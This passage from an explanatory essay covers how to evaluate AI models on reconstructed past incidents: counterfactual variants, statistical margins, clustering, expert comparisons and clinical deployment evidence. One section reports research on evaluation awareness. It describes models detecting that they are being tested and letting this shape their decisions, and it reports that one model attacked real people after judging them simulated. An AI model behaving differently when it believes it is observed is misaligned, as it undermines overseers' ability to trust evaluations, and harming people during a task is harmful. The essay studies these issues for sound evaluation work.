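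When a model gets a twin wrong, the evaluator can't immediately tell whether the model answered from memory, overlooked the edit or always prefers the same option. Obscure incidents help isolate the effect of memory because the model is less likely to have memorized them. Suppose accuracy falls from 90 percent on the originals to 50 percent on the twins for famous incidents, but only from 80 to 70 percent for obscure ones. The twins themselves may account for about 10 points of the 40-point drop on famous incidents, and memory is the most likely reason for the other 30.

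A model can also recognise that a case has been altered. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), several models gave the classic answer to a variant of the Monty Hall problem in which the right answer was reversed, but some stronger models recognised the source of reworded problems. A model that knows the original case could guess that the evaluator changed it to reverse the right answer, and reverse its own answer without weighing the facts. Including variants with irrelevant edits guards against this, because the right answer to those stays the same, and a model that reverses its answer whenever a famous case looks different will get them wrong.

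Using a language model to write the variants saves time but often produces invalid ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) asked six models to make small, medically plausible edits that would change a question's correct answer to a specified alternative. Only 228 of 900 attempts were valid. In 57.3 percent of the failures, or about 385 attempts, the edit didn't change the correct answer. An evaluator who used those variants would mark correct answers as wrong.

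Approval by other models is not enough to show that the variants are valid. For MedEinst, GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro voted on whether each altered case supported its new diagnosis, and a pair needed two votes to pass. When the same models had to make the diagnoses themselves, they got both cases right in only 11 to 16 percent of pairs, so they were evidently better at accepting a suggested diagnosis than at finding it. Much stronger support comes from four physicians, who later checked 1,500 of the pairs and found 96.1 percent valid.

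Model-written text may also have a recognisable style. If every twin sounds slightly smoother than its original, a model could learn to treat the two differently because of their style rather than the decisive fact. A model may also respond differently to text that it wrote itself. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write their variants, so they left it out of the models they tested.

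Even a flawless set of variants can reveal a model's faults but can't rule them out. Gardner and colleagues point out that a model that passes may still fail on an edit nobody thought of.

### Making and checking a set

1. **Choose the decisive fact before running any model.** The evaluator starts from a finished case, writes down which facts the right answer depends on, and works out how far each would have to change to reverse it. Gardner and colleagues advise against looking at a model's answers while editing, because the edits then tend to target that model's quirks.

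2. **Make several variants of each case.** *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) lists six ways to edit evidence: negate, remove, insert, intensify, weaken or replace it. Each case needs at least one decisive edit and one irrelevant edit of similar length, so that the amount of changed text doesn't give away the answer. If the decisive fact is a number, such as a temperature or a height, three or four steps in between will show how the model's confidence changes.

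3. **Follow up the consequences.** Someone reads the whole case and marks every sentence that depends on the changed fact. For the higher aircraft, these would include the altitude readings, the position and the time since take-off. If correcting them means rewriting half the case, a different edit is probably better.

4. **Treat both versions alike.** If a model rewrites the twin, it should rewrite the original too. The instructions, point of view and order of the options should also be identical.

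5. **Have experts decide without knowing which version is real.** Each expert sees only one version of a case and says what they would do and why. The evaluator keeps a decisive edit if most of them change their answer, and an irrelevant one if they don't. If they split on the twin, it has no single right answer and shouldn't count towards the pair score.

6. **Look for signs of editing.** New readers get a mixture of originals and variants and try to pick out the real ones. They should do no better than chance, apart from incidents they recognise. A simple text classifier can do the same and may notice patterns in wording that people miss.

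7. **Run every version several times.** Each run takes place in a separate conversation, so that the model can't compare the versions. Repeating the original shows how often the answer changes by chance, and the evaluator should measure this in the same way as the effect of the edits.

8. **Report the parts as well as the total.** The report should give the scores on originals, twins and pairs, the share of wrong twins that got the original's answer, and how often irrelevant edits changed the decision. Famous and obscure incidents should have separate figures.

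The main requirement is experts' time. Gardner and colleagues' edits usually took one to three minutes each, though edits for a test of grammatical analysis took about 15. An edit to an accident case can take hours, because someone has to correct every fact that depends on the change and a panel has to agree on the answer. Fifty well-checked pairs are therefore a more realistic goal than thousands, and the evaluator should keep most of them private.

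## What a score on past cases says about new decisions

Most evaluators can afford only a few dozen well-checked cases, so their scores are fairly rough. Suppose a model gets 42 of 60 cases right, or 70 percent. If the cases are independent and come at random from the decisions that interest the evaluator, the 95 percent margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 60) ≈ 0.12.

If a model scores 70 percent with a margin of error of about 12 points either way, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58 to 82 percent. Narrowing the margin to five points would take more than 320 cases.

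A second model that gets 48 of the same 60 cases right is ahead by ten percentage points, but that lead could easily be luck. Suppose the second model alone was right in ten cases and the first alone in four. If the models were equally good, each of those 14 cases would be a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as ten to four would come up about 18 percent of the time.

A larger collection reduces this kind of uncertainty but not the bias from choosing cases by their outcome.

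### Several questions about one incident

It is cheaper to take three decision points from each of 20 incidents than to build 60 separate cases. But a model that doesn't understand how cold affects rubber will probably get all three questions about *Challenger* wrong for the same reason. Statisticians call this *clustering*. If each incident supplies *m* of the *n* items, and ρ is the correlation between answers about the same incident, the items are worth about

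*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones.

| Correlation within an incident | 60 items are worth | Margin of error at 70% correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 12 points |
| 0.5 | 30 | 16 points |
| 1 | 20 | 20 points |

Medical trials have the same problem. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial in 16 Kenyan clinics that enrolled 9,691 patients but randomised the 103 clinical officers who treated them. Officers saw an average of about 94 patients each. Even a correlation of 0.01 between patients of the same officer would reduce the effective sample size to about 5,000 patients.

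Counterfactual variants and repeated runs of the same incident are clustered too. The simplest remedy is to average all of an incident's items into one score and calculate the margin of error from how much those scores vary between incidents. If incidents resemble each other, for instance because ten of them come from the same airline, the evaluator should treat the airline as the group.

### Recognising a test

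A model that has never heard of an incident may still realise that someone is testing it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran an alignment test on a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, and in 96 percent of runs the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The test didn't use accident cases, and the figure doesn't measure how often this changed the model's decisions.

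In its own audits of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic checked whether the model's awareness of being tested affected its decisions. A judge model scored each transcript from 1 to 10, using readings of the audited model's internal activity. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connected this awareness to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But Anthropic gives little indication of whether those choices became safer or riskier, or by how much, as the LessWrong writer cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

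Models are also fairly good at spotting tests when asked. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models rate 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. Depending on the model, a random test transcript was rated as more test-like than a random real one 76 to 89 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. These scores are closer to an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, since the question itself raises the possibility of a test.

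Researchers disagree about how much a model's suspicion that it is being tested changes its behavior. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one experiment in which adding or removing a model's written thoughts about being in a test changed how often it acted covertly, and another that found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during an AISI security test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in simulated replications, the model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated.

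A model that suspects an incident case is a test might guess that something goes wrong in it, because nobody would write a test about an ordinary day, and stop where it would have continued in real work. Or it might take more risks because nobody can get hurt. The evaluator can't correct the score without knowing which is happening.

Real material might make a test harder to recognise, but no published study appears to have compared reconstructed incidents with invented ones on this point. A model may also recognise a test from the task itself, however well the evaluator writes it. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the setting, and notes that some suspicion may be unavoidable because models probably don't yet do many high-stakes jobs. A model has much more reason to suspect a test when it is put in command of a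 Soviet missile-warning bunker than when it is given an emergency-room note to read.

Evaluators could measure realism with a method from *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), in which a judge model sees one invented transcript and one from a real user, and decides which is more likely to be real. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) applies this method to tests that continue real working sessions. The researchers rate both the original session and the continuation, so any drop in realism comes from what they added. They also include sessions with misbehavior among the real ones, because otherwise the judge could treat misbehavior as a sign of a test. For incident cases, the real comparison texts should likewise include some emergencies.

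### Comparing the model with people

Petrov had only a few minutes to decide, with a siren sounding and responsibility for what followed. A model reading his case faces none of this pressure, and neither does an expert at a desk. If either makes a better choice than the person in the record, that doesn't show they would have done better in that person's place. The comparison is also unfair if every case is an accident, as with the Chandler crashes.

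The people involved had some advantages too, such as being able to see how ill a patient looked.

Comparing a model with experts who read the same text is fairer, but it supports a narrower claim. *Performance evaluation of large language models* compared five models with 15 junior emergency doctors at diagnosing 154 past cases from a Chinese hospital. DeepSeek-V3 got the main diagnosis right in 90.0 percent of cases, and the doctors in 77.5 percent. This is evidence that the model was better than those doctors at diagnosing from a file. But the test left out collecting the information for the file, which somebody in an emergency room has to do first, and senior doctors might have scored higher.

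In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), Google's AMIE system interviewed patients with urgent complaints at a primary care clinic. Its diagnoses and treatment plans were similar in overall quality to those of the clinic's physicians, although AMIE could communicate only by text and had no access to health records. A similar clinic would learn more from this comparison than from a score on past files, because the comparison was closer to real work.

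| Comparison | Claim it can support |
|---|---|
| The model and the people in the incident | On the written case, the model chose better or worse than they did |
| The model and experts who read the same case | The model decides better or worse than those experts from a file |
| The model and experts who read it under time pressure | The same, in conditions somewhat closer to the job |
| The model and staff who see the same live cases | The model does better or worse than people at work there |
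| Staff with and without the model's advice | Giving staff the model helps or doesn't |

### From past records to live patients

Medicine has the best evidence on whether results from past cases carry over to new ones, though there isn't much of it. The review *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety* found that only 16 of the records it covered (5.8 percent) reported a randomised evaluation.

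One inexpensive live test is a *silent deployment*, in which a system processes new cases but clinicians don't see its output. *TRIAGE* recommends this for detecting changes in performance without affecting care. Testing whether the system improves decisions requires a trial in which clinicians see its output.

In *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the same system on past and live clinical notes. The system identifies side effects of cancer immunotherapy. They scored it with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when the system misses side effects or reports ones that aren't there. On 263 past notes, it scored 0.92 for current side effects and 0.91 for earlier ones. On 884 new notes from a three-month silent deployment in 2025, it scored 0.72 and 0.79.

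The live scores also cover whether staff attributed the problem to the drug in their notes and how certain they were. Those questions don't explain the drop, because the system had scored at least 0.92 on them with the past notes. Gallifant and colleagues attribute the drop to changes in how staff wrote notes and in the mix of patients. Another likely cause is that they had tried various combinations of model and design on the 263 notes and reported the best one. The top score in such a comparison is usually partly due to luck. An evaluator who picks the top model on 60 incident cases should expect some of its lead to disappear for the same reason.

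This system only had to find information in notes. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) studied care decisions and found that whether the model appeared to help depended on who graded the decisions. At two Nigerian clinics, health workers wrote a care plan for each patient, received feedback from a language model and revised the plan. A physician who had examined the same patient then rated both versions without being told which was which. For 59 patients, academic doctors also rated both versions from the written notes.

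| Who rated the plans | Patients | Plans with an error before feedback | Change after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic doctors, from notes | 59 | 63.4% | −15.8 points |
| On-site physicians, same patients | 59 | 93.2% | −3.6 points |
| On-site physicians, main sample | 450 | 64.2% | −0.9 points |

Only the academic doctors saw a statistically significant improvement. The 59 patients weren't typical, because the researchers chose cases where the on-site physicians had judged the first plan very harmful or the change between plans large. The 3.6-point drop is also uncertain by about nine points either way, so chance may account for part of the disagreement.

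A manual review suggested that most of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academic doctors, who had more training, may have been right that the extra treatment would prevent harm later, or the on-site physicians may have learned from talking to the patients that it wouldn't work. In a separate check using laboratory tests, the feedback didn't help health workers detect significantly more cases of malaria, urinary infections or anaemia.

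Like the academic doctors, anyone who grades a reconstructed incident has only the file to go on. They may think better of a model's thorough answer than someone who was there would.

In Kenya, researchers measured results for patients as well as the quality of decisions. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) reported that clinicians with the AI Consult tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. Reviewers identified the errors from the records afterwards. A later trial randomised 103 clinical officers to test a newer version of the tool. Decisions and documentation improved again, but treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0 percent of those whose clinicians did not, a difference that was not statistically significant, according to ReachMD.

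The tool may still have helped some patients. According to epocrates, treatment failures were so rare that detecting a modest benefit would take more than 100,000 patients. A trial that measures only outcomes can therefore miss a real improvement in decisions, which is one reason to grade the decisions too.

### Which model is better, and how often it will be right

Scores on past cases are usually more reliable for ranking two models than for predicting how often either will be right. In Zhu and colleagues' hospital audit, for example, the leaky summaries raised every score but barely changed the models' ranking. The ranking can still change if the mix of cases in the test differs from the mix in the workplace.

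| Model | Routine cases | Hard cases | Test with 50% hard cases | Workplace with 5% hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 50% | 70% | 88% |
| B | 80% | 70% | 75% | 79.5% |

Model B scores higher than Model A on the test but is right less often at work. In 100 decisions at work, B makes one fewer mistake than A on hard cases and 9.5 more on routine ones. B is therefore the better choice if a mistake on a hard case is more than 9.5 times as bad as one on a routine case. To see this, the evaluator has to report results on the two kinds of case separately and find out how common each kind is at work.

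Live results also tend to arrive late. The Kenyan trial enrolled its last patient in July 2025 and was published in June 2026. By then, developers had released several newer models. An evaluator could run the model from an old trial and a new one on the same past cases. If the new model does clearly better, there is some reason to expect it to do at least as well as the old one with live patients, although the drop in performance from past to live cases may differ between models.

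An evaluator who wants to claim that a model will be right 80 percent of the time in a particular job needs to test it on new cases from that job and record its answers before anyone knows the outcomes. A busy emergency room could provide 60 patients with abdominal pain fairly quickly. A missile-warning bunker might not have 60 serious alarms in a century, so an evaluator could compare two models on past alarms and drills but couldn't say with any confidence how often either would be right about real alarms in the future.
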